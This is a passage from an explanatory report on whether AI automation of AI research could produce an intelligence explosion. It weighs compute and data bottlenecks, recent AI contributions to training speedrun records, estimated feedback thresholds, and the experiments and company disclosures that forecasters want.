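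Forethought replies that better algorithms also make experiments more efficient, so a fixed cluster could run more of them over time. This works when researchers can test an idea on a model of fixed ability, because training such a model takes less compute as algorithms improve. Better algorithms help less when researchers have to test the idea at the largest scale available, because each such test uses the same share of the cluster however good the algorithms are.

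### Whether better data could replace growing compute

If past gains came mainly from better data, a fixed stock of chips might be less of an obstacle to further progress. Ho suggests that AI systems might keep improving by building better environments for reinforcement learning, though the gain from data could also depend on scale. He and Whitfill had earlier suggested that evidence of a large role for data should instead make an intelligence explosion seem less likely.

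Davidson examines two ways data could slow an explosion. First, companies have improved their data largely by filtering human text and paying experts for good examples. Once AI systems surpass the best experts, they will have to create better examples themselves. Second, new methods lack the millions of tutorials, discussions and programs from which today's models learned about the Transformer. An AI system might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on methods it had just invented.

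He expects these problems to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because they would make every step harder by about the same proportion. If each doubling in Forethought's faster case took 50% longer, the model would reach its limit in 12 months instead of 8, and each doubling would still be quicker than the last.

The argument fails if the difficulty keeps growing. Suppose producing better data adds a further 40% to the work with every doubling. The number of papers needed would then grow 2.1-fold each time instead of 1.5-fold, and progress would slow. Davidson gives reasons to expect the added difficulty to stay constant, such as that reinforcement learning can produce solutions better than any human example, but he has not measured it.

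Automated researchers could at least test data filters by training small models on different selections of text, as Li and colleagues did. But the gains may not last at larger scales. Forethought's notes cite a study in which filtering helped at small compute budgets, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

### What AI systems have contributed so far

The measured gains from AI systems are still small, and the clearest examples, in nanochat and the NanoGPT speedrun, come from small models. AI agents had helped to set four speedrun records by March 2026, three of which came mainly from better use of the hardware.

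Gains of that kind have an upper limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double it. The same limit applies if two processes each take half of the training compute and AI can improve only one of them. Progress could then accelerate for a while and slow down once the other process took up most of the compute.

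Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the feedback is while humans still do part of the research. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: r, the effect of AI capabilities on research effort, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities. To reach that threshold, they calculate, each additional point on Epoch AI's combined capabilities index (ECI) would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, roughly 60% of the required effect. The 9% comes from reported speedups for engineers, and research may not have sped up as much, but they see signs that the effect is growing.

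Faster progress at a company is weak evidence that AI caused it. Anthropic's scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and many people credited its coding agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) suggests that Anthropic could instead have been getting the same gains from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. OpenAI's scores sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were much weaker.

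Ho and Whitfill think forecasters would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of historical data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress each group makes. They also propose testing whether methods found in small runs still work in large ones, and measuring the effect of data separately, as Patel and Han have since done for small models. The large-scale tests would need as much compute as a frontier training run, so few organizations could carry them out.

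Companies could provide some of the missing evidence without new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish their own rates of efficiency progress, the share of technical advances that AI systems produce, and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems. The researchers found no public data on how much compute any company uses to run AI systems for research.
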